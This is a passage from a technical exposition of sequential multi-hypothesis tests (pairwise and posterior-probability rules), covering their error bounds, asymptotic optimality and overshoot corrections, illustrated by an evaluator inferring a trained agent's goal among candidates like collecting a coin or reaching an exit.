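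Computing the curved edges soon becomes impractical as the number of goals grows. An evaluator that stores V for every combination of whole percentages needs 5,151 values for three goals and about 4.3 trillion for ten.

The problem is simpler when all the distributions belong to one exponential family, a class that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions. Wang shows that a few running totals then determine all the posterior probabilities. For normal distributions with a common, known variance, one total is enough for any number of candidate means. Wang computes the optimal test for ten means, where the acceptance regions are intervals for the running total that change with each observation. The three-action agent needs two totals, such as its trips to the coin and to the exit, even if the evaluator has twenty candidate goals. But the number of totals grows with the number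 of kinds of behavior recorded, so an evaluator who records many kinds soon loses this advantage.

### Cutting off the corners

Part of each acceptance region is easy to find, whatever the shape of its edge. One more observation adds c to the expected loss. If the evaluator would be wrong with probability c or less by stopping now, continuing can't reduce that loss, so the evaluator should stop whenever some goal has a probability of at least 1 − c. In the triangle, the points that meet this condition form a small triangle at each corner, bounded by a line parallel to the opposite side.

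Novikov's simplified test, which leaves out the value of future observations, reduces to these straight cuts when all errors carry the same loss. With two goals it reduces to the SPRT, so the simplification does no harm. With three or more, the cut-off corners are smaller than the true acceptance regions, and an evaluator who used 1 − c as the threshold would never stop too early but would often stop too late. The evaluator can correct this by moving the straight lines, choosing thresholds that meet a permitted error probability.

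Baum and Veeravalli's rule does this. Let π_k be the prior probability of goal k and π_k(n) its posterior probability after n observations. Each goal gets a positive constant A_k, and the test runs as follows:

1. After each observation, multiply each goal's probability by the probability it gave to the observed action, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.
2. If some goal k has π_k(n) > 1/(1 + A_k), stop and accept the goal with the largest posterior probability. Otherwise take another observation.

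A smaller A_k makes the test for goal k stricter. With A_k = 1/49, the evaluator accepts goal k only when its posterior probability exceeds 98%. If every A_k is at most 1, every threshold is at least one half, so no two goals can pass at once.

In terms of the log-likelihood ratios λ_kj from the pairwise test, the condition for accepting goal k is

Σ_{j≠k} (π_j/π_k) e^(−λ_kj(n)) < A_k.

The left-hand side is the odds against goal k. Armitage's test requires each rival to be unlikely enough on its own, while this test limits the rivals' total probability, so one rival can be a little more likely if the others are very unlikely.

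When one of the candidate goals is true and no other makes the same predictions, the odds against it tend to zero and the test stops with probability 1. Novikov's proof for the simplified test also gives an upper bound on the probability that the test is still running after n trials. To calculate it, one multiplies the probabilities that the true goal and a rival give each action, takes the square root of each product and adds up the roots, repeating this for each rival. In the three-goal example the sum is 0.893. With equal priors and a threshold of 98%, the bound is then 14 × 0.893^n, which is 1.6% after 60 trials. An evaluator can use such a bound to check whether a limited budget is likely to be enough.

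### Error bounds

Let α_k be the probability, averaged over the prior, that the test accepts goal k when the agent has a different goal:

α_k = Σ_{j≠k} π_j P_j(accept k).

On every record where the test accepts k, the odds against k are below A_k. The rivals' likelihoods, weighted by their priors, therefore add up to less than A_k π_k times the likelihood of k. Adding over all such records gives

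α_k ≤ π_k A_k P_k(accept k) ≤ π_k A_k.

The total error probability, α, is the sum of the α_k. If all goals share one constant A, summing the middle expression gives A times the probability of a right verdict, so α ≤ A(1 − α), or

α ≤ A/(1 + A).

The same result follows from the stopping rule. When the test stops, the accepted goal has a posterior probability above 1/(1 + A), so the chance that it is wrong is below A/(1 + A). This bound holds for every record, so it also holds on average. An evaluator who allows a total error of 2% can require a posterior probability above 98%.

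These bounds limit the error rate averaged over the prior, but not the error rate for an agent with a particular goal. Suppose the evaluator thinks that 99% of agents want the coin, 0.5% want the exit and 0.5% want to avoid the guard. "Collect the coin" then passes the 98% threshold before the first trial. Even if the evaluator insists on one trial and the agent avoids the guard in it, the probability of the coin only falls to 98.02%, so the test still accepts "collect the coin". The test therefore misclassifies every agent that wants to avoid the guard, even though its average error is below 2%.

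The proof does give a bound for each separate confusion:

P_j(accept k) ≤ (π_k/π_j) A_k.

This bound is weakest when the true goal is rare and the accepted one is common. A safety evaluator may well care most about a rare goal, so they should check the bound before relying on the average.

### Choosing the constants

If all goals share one constant A, the designer only has to set A = α/(1 − α). When some goals are easier to establish than others, giving each goal its own constant can shorten the test.

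The bound α_k ≤ π_k A_k ignores overshoot. A closer approximation is α_k ≈ π_k γ_k A_k, where γ_k is the long-run average of e^(−overshoot) when the agent has goal k. γ_k lies between 0 and 1 and can be calculated from renewal theory. *Randomized Sensor Selection in Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2009) therefore sets each constant A_k to α_k/(π_k γ_k). The evaluator still has to decide how to divide the permitted error among the goals.

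Let D_k be the divergence between goal k and its nearest rival. By a limit theorem that belongs with the optimality results, the expected sample size under goal k is close to ln(1/A_k)/D_k when errors are rare. Relaxing A_k by 1% then saves about 0.01/D_k observations when k is true, and adds 1% of γ_k A_k to the error, both weighted by π_k. The best division of the error gives every goal the same exchange rate between observations and errors, so γ_k A_k D_k must be equal for all goals. This leads to

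A_k = α / (γ_k D_k S), where S = Σ_j π_j/D_j.

Goals that take longer to establish get a larger share of the permitted error. An evaluator who doesn't know γ_k can set it to 1. The π_k A_k then add up to exactly α, so the proven bound still holds, though the test is somewhat stricter than necessary. When the log-likelihood ratio moves in equal jumps, as in the coin example, the overshoot doesn't settle into a smooth long-run pattern, so simulation is a better way to adjust the constants.

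Take, for example, normal observations with unit variance and possible means of −0.3, 0 and 0.6, and a permitted total error of 1%. With equal priors, the formulas above give these values:

| True mean | Divergence from nearest rival | A_k | Posterior probability required | Approximate expected sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.045 | 0.0159 | 98.4% | 92 |
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.0159 | 98.4% | 92 |
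| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.0047 | 99.5% | 30 |

The last column averages 71.3 observations. Overshoot adds about four observations when the true mean is −0.3 or 0 and about two when it is 0.6, which raises the average to roughly 75. The best fixed-size test needs 210 observations, nearly three times as many.

Part of the saving comes from the unequal distances between the means. A fixed-size test has to be long enough to separate the close pair, −0.3 and 0, so it doesn't need most of its observations when the true mean is 0.6, where the sequential test stops early. The fixed-size test's error rate averages 1% but varies with the true mean. It is about 1.5% for each of the two close means and almost zero for 0.6.

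### The two tests on the same agent

For the agent with three possible goals, take a permitted error of α = 0.02 and equal priors. The posterior test then has A = 0.02/0.98 = 1/49. If the coin leads the exit by x counts and the guard by y, the test accepts it when

3^(−x) + 3^(−y) < 1/49 = 0.0204.

Two leads of 4 give 0.0247, which is too high for the test to stop. Leads of 4 and 5 give 0.0165, so it stops there. The pairwise test, at its standard threshold of (M − 1)/α = 100, stops only when both leads reach at least 5.

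On the invented record that the pairwise test decided at trial 15, the posterior probabilities develop like this:

| Trial | Action | Collect the coin | Reach the exit | Avoid the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exit | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | coin | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| 3 | coin | 69.2% | 23.1% | 7.7% |
| 4 | exit | 47.4% | 47.4% | 5.3% |
| 5 | coin | 73.0% | 24.3% | 2.7% |
| 6 | coin | 89.0% | 9.9% | 1.1% |
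| 7 | guard | 87.1% | 9.7% | 3.2% |
| 8 | coin | 95.3% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 9 | coin | 98.4% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

The posterior test accepts the coin at trial 9. The agent's next trip is to the exit, which would have lowered the coin's posterior probability back to about 96%. The pairwise test takes another six trials because both leads must reach 5.

On average, the posterior test takes about 12 trials and the pairwise test about 15. This gap comes more from how the thresholds are set than from the rules themselves. The pairwise test's actual error probability is about 0.5%, far below the permitted 2%, while the posterior test's is about 1.4%. A pairwise test with a required lead of 4 would also meet the target, taking about 12 trials with an error probability of about 1.6%. But the standard bound on its error probability is 2/81, or about 2.5%, so the evaluator would need a simulation to know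 that it meets the target.

With equal priors, the posterior test at A = α/(1 − α) never stops later than the pairwise test at its standard threshold. When the pairwise test stops, each of the M − 1 rivals is at most α/(M − 1) times as likely as the accepted goal. These ratios sum to at most α, which is less than A, so the posterior test stops at the same trial or has already stopped.

The pairwise test gives a stronger guarantee in return, because it limits the error to α under each goal separately. To get the same guarantee from the posterior test with equal priors, the evaluator must set A = α/(M − 1). The rivals' combined likelihood, relative to the leading goal's, must then be below the limit that the pairwise test applies to each rival, so the posterior test never stops sooner than the pairwise one. In the example, the two tests become identical, and both need leads of 5 and 5.

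### Priors, losses and groups of goals

If the evaluator has good reason to trust the prior, the posterior probability at stopping is the probability that the verdict is right for this particular record. This remains true if the evaluator runs out of time and has to stop the test early. The pairwise test doesn't provide this probability, but an evaluator can calculate it from the test's running sums and a prior.

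Without such a reason, the prior can do harm. Suppose it gives the coin a probability of 0.8 and the other two goals 0.1 each, with the threshold still at 98%. The test now accepts the coin when it leads one of the other goals by only 2 and the other by 3. To be accepted, "avoid the guard" must lead the coin by 6 and the exit by 5, or the coin by 7 and the exit by 4. This is efficient if 80% of agents want the coin, but the bound on the probability of mistaking a guard avoider for a coin collector is 8/49, about 16%.

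The prior's effect on the required leads doesn't grow as the permitted error shrinks. A goal that starts nine times as probable as a rival has a head start of two counts, whether the evaluator requires a lead of 4 or of 20. The choice of prior therefore matters most in short tests with loose thresholds.

Statisticians often use a prior without believing in it. They construct a test with it, then judge the test by its error probabilities under each hypothesis. Novikov calls this use "opportunistic" and gives Wald and Wolfowitz's proof for the SPRT as an example. An evaluator can do the same by starting with equal probabilities for the goals and using simulation to check the test's error rates under each goal.

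Unequal losses protect more directly against a particular mistake. Veeravalli and Baum (1995) extended the posterior test to unequal losses in *Asymptotic efficiency of a sequential multihypothesis test*. Bartroff and Tartakovsky write the general problem with a separate loss L_ij for accepting goal j when the agent has goal i. In Novikov's version of the rule, the evaluator uses the posterior probabilities to calculate the expected loss of each verdict, and stops when the smallest expected loss is below a fixed limit.

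Suppose missing a guard avoider has a loss of 100, every other mistake has a loss of 1, and the limit on expected loss is 0.02. With equal priors, the evaluator accepts the coin when it leads the exit by 4 and the guard by 9, or when it leads them by 5 and 8. Because the expected loss at stopping never exceeds 0.02, the probability of missing a guard avoider is at most 0.06%. The pairwise test's matrix of thresholds gives similar protection and is easier to set up for an evaluator who thinks in terms of permitted error rates, while the loss version suits one who can say how bad each mistake would be. The loss version's protection again depends on the prior. If guard avoiders had a prior probability of 0.5% instead of a third, the same losses and limit would guarantee only that the test misses at most 4% of them.

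Posterior probabilities also make it easy to combine goals. If the list contains "collect the coin" and "collect anything yellow", and the evaluator regards both as harmless, it can add their probabilities and compare the sum with the threshold. The test can then stop even if the two goals predict the same actions, in which case neither alone would ever pass a threshold above one half. Wang's example of a curved boundary concerns such a group. The sum discards the goals' relative probabilities, which affect how useful the next observation would be, so the evaluator may stop slightly too early or too late.

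The pairwise test needs only additions and comparisons, while the posterior test also needs an exponential for each rival. After a long record, the likelihoods become too small for a computer to store, so programmers keep the log-likelihoods and subtract the largest before taking exponentials. The extra arithmetic mattered in 1950, when a tester might plot the observations by hand, but it is negligible when each observation is a full episode of an agent's behavior.

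## Why both tests are nearly the fastest possible

For the agent that may want to get the coin, reach the exit or avoid the guard, the posterior test took about 12 trials on average and the pairwise test about 15. A test with a more elaborate stopping region might need fewer, but only down to a limit. The candidate goals fix the average rate at which evidence arrives, and any test needs a minimum amount of evidence to keep its errors rare. Dividing that amount by the rate gives a lower bound on the expected sample size of any test. When the permitted error is small, the expected sample sizes of both tests are close to this bound in relative terms.

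### A lower bound for every test

Take any test that gives a wrong verdict with probability at most alpha, whichever candidate goal is true, where alpha is below one half. It may stop for any reason that depends only on the record so far. If i is the true goal and j is any rival, then

E_i[T] ≥ kl(1 − alpha, alpha) / D(i||j).

Here kl(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, in which "yes" has probability p and q:

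kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Wald's identity gives the average log-likelihood ratio at stopping as E_i[λ_ij(T)] = D(i||j) E_i[T]. We can assume the expected sample size E_i[T] is finite, since otherwise there is nothing to prove. The rest of the proof shows that this average can't be small.

Now ignore everything about the record except whether the test accepted i. Let p be the probability of that verdict when i is true, and q its probability when j is true. Among the runs that accept i, the average of e^(−λ_ij(T)) under goal i is q/p, by the same change of measure that gave the error bounds. The exponential curve bends upward, so by Jensen's inequality the average of λ_ij(T) over these runs is at least ln(p/q). Over the remaining runs it is at least ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)], for the same reason. Weighting the two averages by p and 1 − p gives

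E_i[λ_ij(T)] ≥ kl(p, q).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality: a summary of the record never contains more evidence than the record itself.

The error limits require p to be at least 1 − alpha, because verdict i is right when i is true, and q to be at most alpha, because verdict i is wrong when j is true. Moving p and q further apart increases kl(p, q), so kl(p, q) is at least kl(1 − alpha, alpha), which equals (1 − 2 alpha) ln[(1 − alpha)/alpha].

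The bound holds for every rival and is highest for the nearest one. In the coin example with alpha = 0.01, the minimum evidence is 0.98 × ln 99 = 4.503 nats, and each trial yields 0.439 nats. So no test of the three goals can average fewer than 10.2 trials.

Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, calculates exactly how much each step of such a proof loses. Applying Wald's identity loses nothing. Keeping only the verdict loses any evidence that varies among runs with the same verdict. Replacing the test's actual error probabilities with the permitted ones loses any unused part of the error allowance.

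The coin example shows both losses. When only the coin and the exit are on the list and the required lead is 5, the log-likelihood ratio always ends at exactly 5 ln 3 or −5 ln 3, so the verdict preserves all the evidence. The actual error probability is 1/244, and kl(243/244, 1/244) divided by 0.439 is 12.4, which equals the test's expected sample size, so no test with that error probability could be faster. The test takes two more trials than the bound of 10.2 only because its error rate is lower than the evaluator asked for.

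With three goals, the pairwise test has a total error probability of about 0.5%, split evenly between the two wrong goals. For these actual error probabilities, the bound is about 13.5 trials, while the test takes about 15. The extra trial and a half is needed for the coin's lead over the second rival to reach 5. By then, its lead over the other rival is often above 5, but the verdict doesn't record the excess.

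### How long the two tests take

The pairwise test stops, at the latest, when the true goal i has a log-likelihood ratio of at least a against every rival. Let D_i be the divergence of goal i from its nearest rival. On average, the ratio against that rival grows by D_i per observation and the others grow at least as fast, so the test should take about a/D_i observations.

The proof takes a small number ε and considers a time n later than (1 + ε)a/D_i. If the test is still running, some λ_ij(n) is below a, so it falls short of its average, nD(i||j), by at least a fraction ε/(1 + ε). The probability of such a large shortfall shrinks exponentially with n. Chernoff's method bounds this probability using the average of e^(−tλ_ij) for one observation, where t is a small positive number. For likelihood ratios, this average is never above 1 and is approximately 1 − tD(i||j).

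The expected sample size E_i[T] is the sum, over n = 0, 1, 2, ..., of the probability that the test is still running after n observations. The terms with n up to (1 + ε)a/D_i are at most 1 each, and the sum of the later terms goes to zero as a grows. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the limit of E_i[T]/a is at most 1/D_i.

At the standard threshold, a = ln(1/alpha) + ln(M − 1). The second term stays fixed as alpha shrinks, so a/ln(1/alpha) tends to 1. So does kl(1 − alpha, alpha)/ln(1/alpha). The ratio of the test's expected sample size to the lower bound therefore tends to 1, which makes the test first-order asymptotically optimal. The argument holds whenever the observations are independent and the divergences are positive and finite. In the coin example, a/D_i gives 5.298/0.439 = 12.1 trials, which is between the bound of 10.2 and the actual average of about 15.

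If the evaluator sets a different threshold a_ij for each pair of goals, the requirement that takes longest to meet determines the time, and the formula becomes the largest value of a_ij/D(i||j). This is why requiring a larger lead over "avoid the guard" slowed the test so much for agents that want the coin.

The posterior test has the same limit because its stopping condition is almost the same. The odds against goal i are a sum of M − 1 terms, one for each rival, so they are at least as large as the largest term and at most M − 1 times as large. The logarithm of the odds therefore differs from that of the largest term by at most ln(M − 1), and the largest term belongs to the rival currently closest. The prior adds another constant. Neither constant grows as alpha shrinks, so neither affects the limit.

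The posterior test's usual guarantee limits the error averaged over the prior, so the error under goal i can be as large as alpha/π_i. Using that larger value in the lower bound again changes the logarithm only by a constant. For example, a prior of one in a thousand lowers the required evidence by about 6.9 nats. That reduction is negligible as alpha approaches zero, but at alpha = 0.01 it is more than the whole requirement.

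### The optimality theorems

First-order optimality is fairly weak. If the optimum is n observations, a test that takes n + 10√n is still first-order optimal, because the ratio of the two tends to 1 as n grows, even though the difference keeps growing. A second-order optimal test stays within a bounded number of observations of the optimum. For a third-order optimal test, the difference tends to zero.

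Lorden (1977), in *Nearly-Optimal Sequential Tests for Finitely Many Parameter Values*, proved the first and strongest of these theorems, which establishes third-order optimality for the pairwise test. Bartroff and Tartakovsky state its conditions: the observations must be independent and identically distributed, and each log-likelihood ratio must have a finite second moment. The tester sets the thresholds for the likelihood ratios by choosing any fixed matrix of positive numbers and dividing it by c. The theorem compares the test with all others whose error probabilities are no larger than its own, either for every pair of true goal and verdict or in total for each true goal. As c tends to zero, the difference between the pairwise test's expected sample size and the smallest in that class also tends to zero, whichever goal is true.

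The comparison uses the test's own error probabilities because a test on discrete data, such as trips to the coin, can rarely hit a chosen error rate exactly. The theorem also requires all the error probabilities to shrink at similar rates, meaning that the ratio of any two of their logarithms tends to 1. If the cost of an observation is allowed to depend on the true goal, these ratios need only stay between fixed positive limits.

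Lorden derived this result from the Bayesian problem in which each observation adds c to the total loss and each wrong verdict has its own loss. With suitable thresholds, the pairwise test's expected total loss exceeds the minimum by an amount that becomes negligible compared with c as c tends to zero. The probability that the test does exactly what the full Bayesian solution would do also tends to 1. Lorden also computed some small binomial cases exactly and found efficiencies of about 97%.

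The theorem is consistent with Novikov's doubt that one test of three hypotheses can be the fastest under all of them. At any fixed error rate, a test may still be faster under one goal by being slower under another. Lorden's result implies that the possible gain shrinks to nothing as errors become rare, but doesn't establish how soon. For success rates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and an error probability of 0.1%, the optimal test that Novikov computed still needed 1.9 fewer observations than the tuned pairwise test when the rate was 0.5, but 1.9 more when it was 0.3.

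Baum and Veeravalli showed in 1994 that, when goal k is true and all the constants A_k tend to zero, the posterior test's stopping time T divided by ln(1/A_k) tends to 1/D_k. An evaluator can use this limit to work out how long the test will take, but proving optimality also requires showing that no other test with comparable errors is faster. Veeravalli and Baum proved this in 1995 for independent observations and for losses that depend on which mistake the test makes. Their result is first-order and concerns the expected sample size.

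Dragalin and colleagues extended the result in 1999 to both tests and to every positive moment of the stopping time T. For any positive r, no test that meets the same limits on error probabilities or expected losses can reduce the average of T^r by more than a vanishing fraction. They proved this for independent observations and then for more general models. *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules* (2024) also covers dependent observations.

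The result for moments rules out finishing most runs very early and letting a few run for a long time, which the lower bound on E_i[T] allows. Suppose a test stopped and accepted i before (1 − 2ε) ln(1/alpha)/D_i observations. The log-likelihood ratio over the nearest rival is usually still below (1 − ε) ln(1/alpha) at that point, so the record is at most alpha^(−(1−ε)) times as probable under i as under the rival. All records that lead the test to accept i have a combined probability of at most alpha under the rival, so these early records have a combined probability of at most alpha^ε under i, which tends to zero as alpha does.

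Stopping times vary widely at ordinary thresholds. In the two-goal coin test with a required lead of k, the mean is about 2.5k trials and the standard deviation is about √(10k). With a lead of 5, the mean is 12.5 trials and the standard deviation is 7.1, so an evaluator who budgets for the average will often run out of trials. With a lead of 50, the mean is 125 and the standard deviation is 22, a much smaller fraction of the mean.

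All these theorems concern tests that must name one goal. The guarantees are weaker if the evaluator only needs to know whether the agent has the intended goal or any one of several bad ones. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a problem of this kind, in which a tester watches several data streams and must decide whether any contains a signal. In general, no test can stay within a bounded number of observations of the optimum for every possible set of affected streams, so only first-order optimality is achievable. A test can still come within a vanishing amount of the smallest possible weighted average, over those sets, of the expected number of observations. Identifying which streams contain signals is harder. First-order optimal procedures already existed for that task, and Liu and Song (2026) develop a second-order theory in *Sequential Multiple Testing*.

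### Overshoot and the second-order correction

The formula a/D_i ignores overshoot. To correct it, suppose there is only one nearest rival. When the threshold is high, the other rivals have almost always fallen behind by the time the nearest one does, so the problem is nearly the same as that of one sum crossing one line. Wald's identity then gives

E_i[T] ≈ (a + κ_i)/D_i,

where κ_i is the average overshoot. Dragalin, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli derived corrections of this kind in a second paper, published in 2000, with the help of renewal theory, the study of how sums of random steps cross a boundary. For the posterior test, a is replaced by ln(1/A_i) + ln(π_j/π_i), where j is the nearest rival, because the other terms in the odds become negligible. When the steps have a finite second moment and are not all multiples of one number, κ_i settles to a constant as the threshold rises.

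The coin example fails both conditions. Its two rivals are equally near, which requires a different correction, and every step is a multiple of ln 3.

For other problems, Lorden's inequality of 1970 bounds the average overshoot. If Z is one step of the sum and Z⁺ is Z with negative values replaced by zero, the average overshoot is at most E[(Z⁺)²]/E[Z], whatever the threshold. The inequality holds for any distribution of steps for which these averages are finite and E[Z] is positive, but the bound can be loose. For normal observations with unit variance and two means 0.3 apart, the bound is 1.26 nats, while the true average overshoot is about 0.19 nats.

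Overshoot adds observations, but it also makes errors rarer, multiplying their probability by the same γ (the average of e^(−overshoot)) that appears in the posterior test's constants. In the normal example γ is about 0.84, so the tester can lower the threshold by ln(1/0.84), about 0.17 nats, and still meet the permitted error. This saves nearly four observations, almost as many as the overshoot adds. The net loss is about a quarter of an observation and comes entirely from variation in the overshoot.

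Lorden's "L-numbers" make this adjustment possible for a whole list of goals. For goals i and j,

L_ij = exp{ −Σ (1/n) [P_j(λ_ij(n) > 0) + P_i(λ_ij(n) ≤ 0)] },

where the sum runs over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The bracket contains the two probabilities that the evidence points the wrong way after n observations. For steps that are not all multiples of one number, γ is L_ij divided by D(i||j), so a computer can find the overshoot correction without simulating the test.

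Novikov's exact calculations for success rates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 make it possible to check the correction. When the true rate is 0.3, the rate of 0.4 is the only nearest rival, with a divergence of 0.0216 nats. The averages at the two strictest error levels imply an overshoot of 0.072 nats. Using that value throughout gives these expected sample sizes for the pairwise test at its standard threshold:

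| Permitted error | Lower bound | Corrected formula | Exact average | Exact average ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.4 | 142.0 | 134.5 | 1.65 |
| 5% | 122.7 | 174.1 | 169.4 | 1.38 |
| 1% | 208.5 | 248.6 | 247.4 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 319.1 | 355.2 | 355.1 | 1.11 |
| 5 in a billion | 884.9 | 920.3 | 920.3 | 1.04 |

The corrected formula is accurate to about half a percent at an error level of 1%. At higher error levels its values are too high because it leaves out runs that end in a wrong verdict, in which the log-likelihood ratio has gone far in the other direction.

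The ratio in the last column tends to 1, as the first-order theorem requires, but the gap between the test and the bound settles at about 35 observations. Overshoot accounts for about three of them. The other 32 come from the term ln(M − 1) = ln 2 in the threshold, which partly reflects a real constraint. When the true rate is 0.4, a test can wrongly accept either 0.3 or 0.5, and the probabilities of these two errors must together stay within one limit. The lower bound for a true rate of 0.3 is based on a single rival, so it allows the probability of wrongly accepting 0.3 to reach the whole limit. No test can do this for both outer rates at once. At an error of 1%, the computed optimum averages 242.0 observations when the rate is 0.3, which is much closer to the pairwise test than to the bound.

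### When errors are not small

All these theorems keep the list of goals and their divergences fixed while the permitted error shrinks. An evaluator is more likely to fix the error at 1% or 5% and consider a longer or more closely spaced list, and the theorems don't guarantee a good approximation in that case. For example, the first-order limit omits ln(M − 1), but with 101 goals and an error of 1%, this term is as large as ln(1/alpha).

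Convergence to the limit can also be very slow. Novikov divided the pairwise test's exact average sample sizes by ln(1/alpha)/D_i. At an error of 5%, the ratios were 1.22, 1.78 and 1.23 for true rates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. At an error of five in a billion, they were still 1.04, 1.24 and 1.04. The ratio for the middle rate converges most slowly because that rate has another candidate rate on each side at nearly the same distance.

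The pairwise test is close to the best available here, even where it needs many more observations than the formula gives, because the formula underestimates how many any test needs. With thresholds tuned to an error of 5%, the pairwise test and Novikov's computed optimum both needed 189.4 observations when the true rate was 0.4, 27% more than the formula gives. At the outer rates, the pairwise test was 4.5% faster than the optimum in one case and 4.3% slower in the other.

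The pairwise test is not always so close to the fastest possible. It took almost 29% more observations in the comparison where Novikov gave the rate of 0.5 nearly all the weight. The error probabilities there were 0.5%, 8.9% and 6.8%, and Lorden's theorem does not apply at errors of that size.

Wang reports much larger losses for the posterior test in simulations with three normal means, where a wrong verdict added 1 to the loss. When neighboring means were 0.2 standard deviations apart and each observation added 0.5, the posterior test's average total loss was 6.749, against 1.328 for the optimal rule. When each observation added 0.1, the averages were 1.999 and 0.936. When neighboring means were one standard deviation apart, the averages differed by about half a percent or less for both observation losses.

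Wang attributes part of the loss to a minimum waiting region, which makes the posterior test continue even when the optimal rule would stop almost at once. If every threshold is at least one half, a test that starts from equal probabilities can't stop until one hypothesis is more probable than the others combined. With means this close together, that takes many observations, and at 0.5 each they cost far more than the added accuracy is worth. The sizes of the reported losses may be unreliable, however, because an evaluator who took one observation at a cost of 0.1 and then guessed would expect to lose at most 0.1 + 0.667 = 0.767, which is less than the 0.936 reported for the optimal rule. The direction of the result is still credible, because the asymptotic argument is weakest when observations are expensive and the hypotheses are similar.

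### Measured costs in an e-mail experiment

Balsubramani measured the gap between the classical limits and the number of observations two sequential tests actually needed, using response rates from a real marketing experiment. Of the customers who received an e-mail about men's merchandise, 1.25% made a purchase, compared with 0.57% of a control group, and 18.28% visited the website, compared with 10.62%.

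In the simpler design, Wald's SPRT uses data only from customers who received the e-mail and tests whether their rate is the control rate or the higher one. With both permitted error rates at 1%, the lower bound on the expected sample size is about 1,480 customers for purchases and about 173 for visits. Balsubramani computed the test's exact expected sample size for permitted error rates from 10% to 0.01% and found that it was between 2% and 14% above the bound.

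Nearly all of this excess arose because the test erred less often than it was allowed to. With Wald's thresholds, the probability of wrongly accepting the higher rate was 77% to 82% of its permitted value. At the test's actual error rates, the expected sample size was only 0.1% to 0.8% above the bound. Keeping only the verdict lost at most 0.04 nats of information, because the overshoot varied little.

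The other design better matches the situation of an evaluator who doesn't know the exact probabilities. It uses a mixture SPRT, which averages the likelihood over many possible values of an unknown effect. The test observes pairs of customers, one from each group, and checks whether the two groups' rates are equal when neither is known in advance. It needed 18% to 62% more pairs than its classical limit. Because the test allows for a difference in either direction, half its error allowance goes to rejecting equality in the wrong direction, which happened in only 3 of 100,000 simulated runs. Splitting the allowance this way loses ln 2 nats. Reducing the record to a verdict lost another 0.52 to 1.07 nats. At the error rates that simulation could estimate directly, the test was 4.7% to 9.1% above the corresponding bound.

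These figures measure how efficient the tests are when the statistical model is right. The response rates come from real customers, but the calculations assume that customers respond independently and at exactly those rates.

The gap was much wider when there were more unknown quantities. Balsubramani also examined the task of finding the most accurate of 34 image classifiers or 11 language models by scoring one model on one test item at a time. At a permitted error of 10%, two standard adaptive methods with a proven stopping threshold used 9 to 15 times as many observations as the classical limit. The largest part of the excess was again unused error allowance, because a threshold with a proven guarantee must be safe for every possible set of accuracies. A common heuristic threshold removed most of it and kept error rates below the permitted level in these cases, but it has no proven guarantee.

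## How similar goals lengthen the test

In every formula for the expected sample size, the divergence from the nearest rival is in the denominator, so a single close rival can make a quick test very slow. Suppose the evaluator adds a fourth goal to the coin example, "collect anything shiny". The exit door has a polished handle, so an agent with this goal goes to the coin with probability 0.5, goes to the exit with probability 0.3 and avoids the guard with probability 0.2. The divergence of the coin goal from this new rival is

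0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.2 ln 1 = 0.0283 nats,

about a fifteenth of its divergence from either of the other two goals.

With four goals and alpha = 0.01, the pairwise test's threshold is ln 300, or 5.704. Dividing it by the divergence from the nearest rival gives the first-order expected sample sizes:

| True goal | Nearest rival | Divergence (nats) | Expected sample size, four goals | Expected sample size, three goals |
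|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | Anything shiny | 0.0283 | 202 | 12 |
| Collect anything shiny | Coin | 0.0305 | 187 | – |
| Reach the exit | Anything shiny | 0.233 | 25 | 12 |
| Avoid the guard | Anything shiny | 0.395 | 14 | 12 |

Adding the new goal makes the test about 17 times as long for an agent that wants the coin, but adds only about two trials for one that wants to avoid the guard. The higher threshold alone would add one trial in either case. Almost all of the remaining increase comes from the similarity between the coin goal and the new goal.

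The invented record that led the three-goal test to accept the coin at trial 15 barely helps to tell the coin goal from the new rival, "anything shiny". The agent went to the coin nine times, went to the exit four times and avoided the guard twice. Each trip to the coin multiplies the likelihood ratio of "coin" over "anything shiny" by 1.2, and each trip to the exit divides it by 1.5. After 15 trials the ratio is 1.2^9 / 1.5^4, or 1.02. The same record makes the coin goal 243 times as likely as the exit goal.

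A better test would not help much, because any test with error probabilities of 1% needs at least 159 trials on average to separate these two goals when the agent wants the coin. Individual runs also vary widely around the average of about 200 trials, with a standard deviation of roughly 115. About one run in twenty takes more than 420 trials.

Similar candidate goals also make the test more sensitive to mistakes in the noise model. Suppose the agent wants the coin but errs in 50% of trials instead of the assumed 40%, with its errors still spread evenly, so that its action probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The log-likelihood ratio of "coin" over "anything shiny" then falls by about 0.01 per trial on average, and the test would accept "anything shiny" in nearly nine runs out of ten. With only the original three goals, the same mistake would rarely change the result, because "coin" would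 still fit the agent's actions much better than the other two.

Trained agents seem to acquire goals that closely resemble other plausible goals. In the maze experiments of Brown and Young, agents trained to reach one colored shape also pursued other objects that shared its features, and shape usually mattered more than color. The agents remained somewhat drawn to features from a first stage of training after a second stage that rewarded something else. An evaluator who lists "red crosses" as a candidate goal for such an agent should probably list "crosses" and "red things" too.

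### From differences in reward to divergence

Evaluators often describe goals as reward functions, so they need to know how a difference in reward becomes a difference in behavior. The softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule, makes the connection explicit. Let Q_i(x) be the value of action x under goal i, meaning the total reward the agent can expect if it takes x and then continues to pursue i. The rule gives action x the probability

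p_i(x) = exp[β Q_i(x)] / Z_i,

where Z_i is the sum of exp[β Q_i(y)] over all actions y. The sharpness β measures how strongly the agent favors better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action.

Let δ(x) = Q_i(x) − Q_j(x) be the difference between the two goals' values for x. One choice of x then contributes βδ(x) + ln(Z_j/Z_i) to the log-likelihood ratio. The quotient Z_j/Z_i equals the average of e^(−βδ) over the choices of an agent with goal i, so

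D(i||j) = β E_i[δ] + ln E_i[e^(−βδ)].

When βδ is small, the second term is close to −β E_i[δ] + (β²/2) Var_i(δ). The averages cancel, leaving

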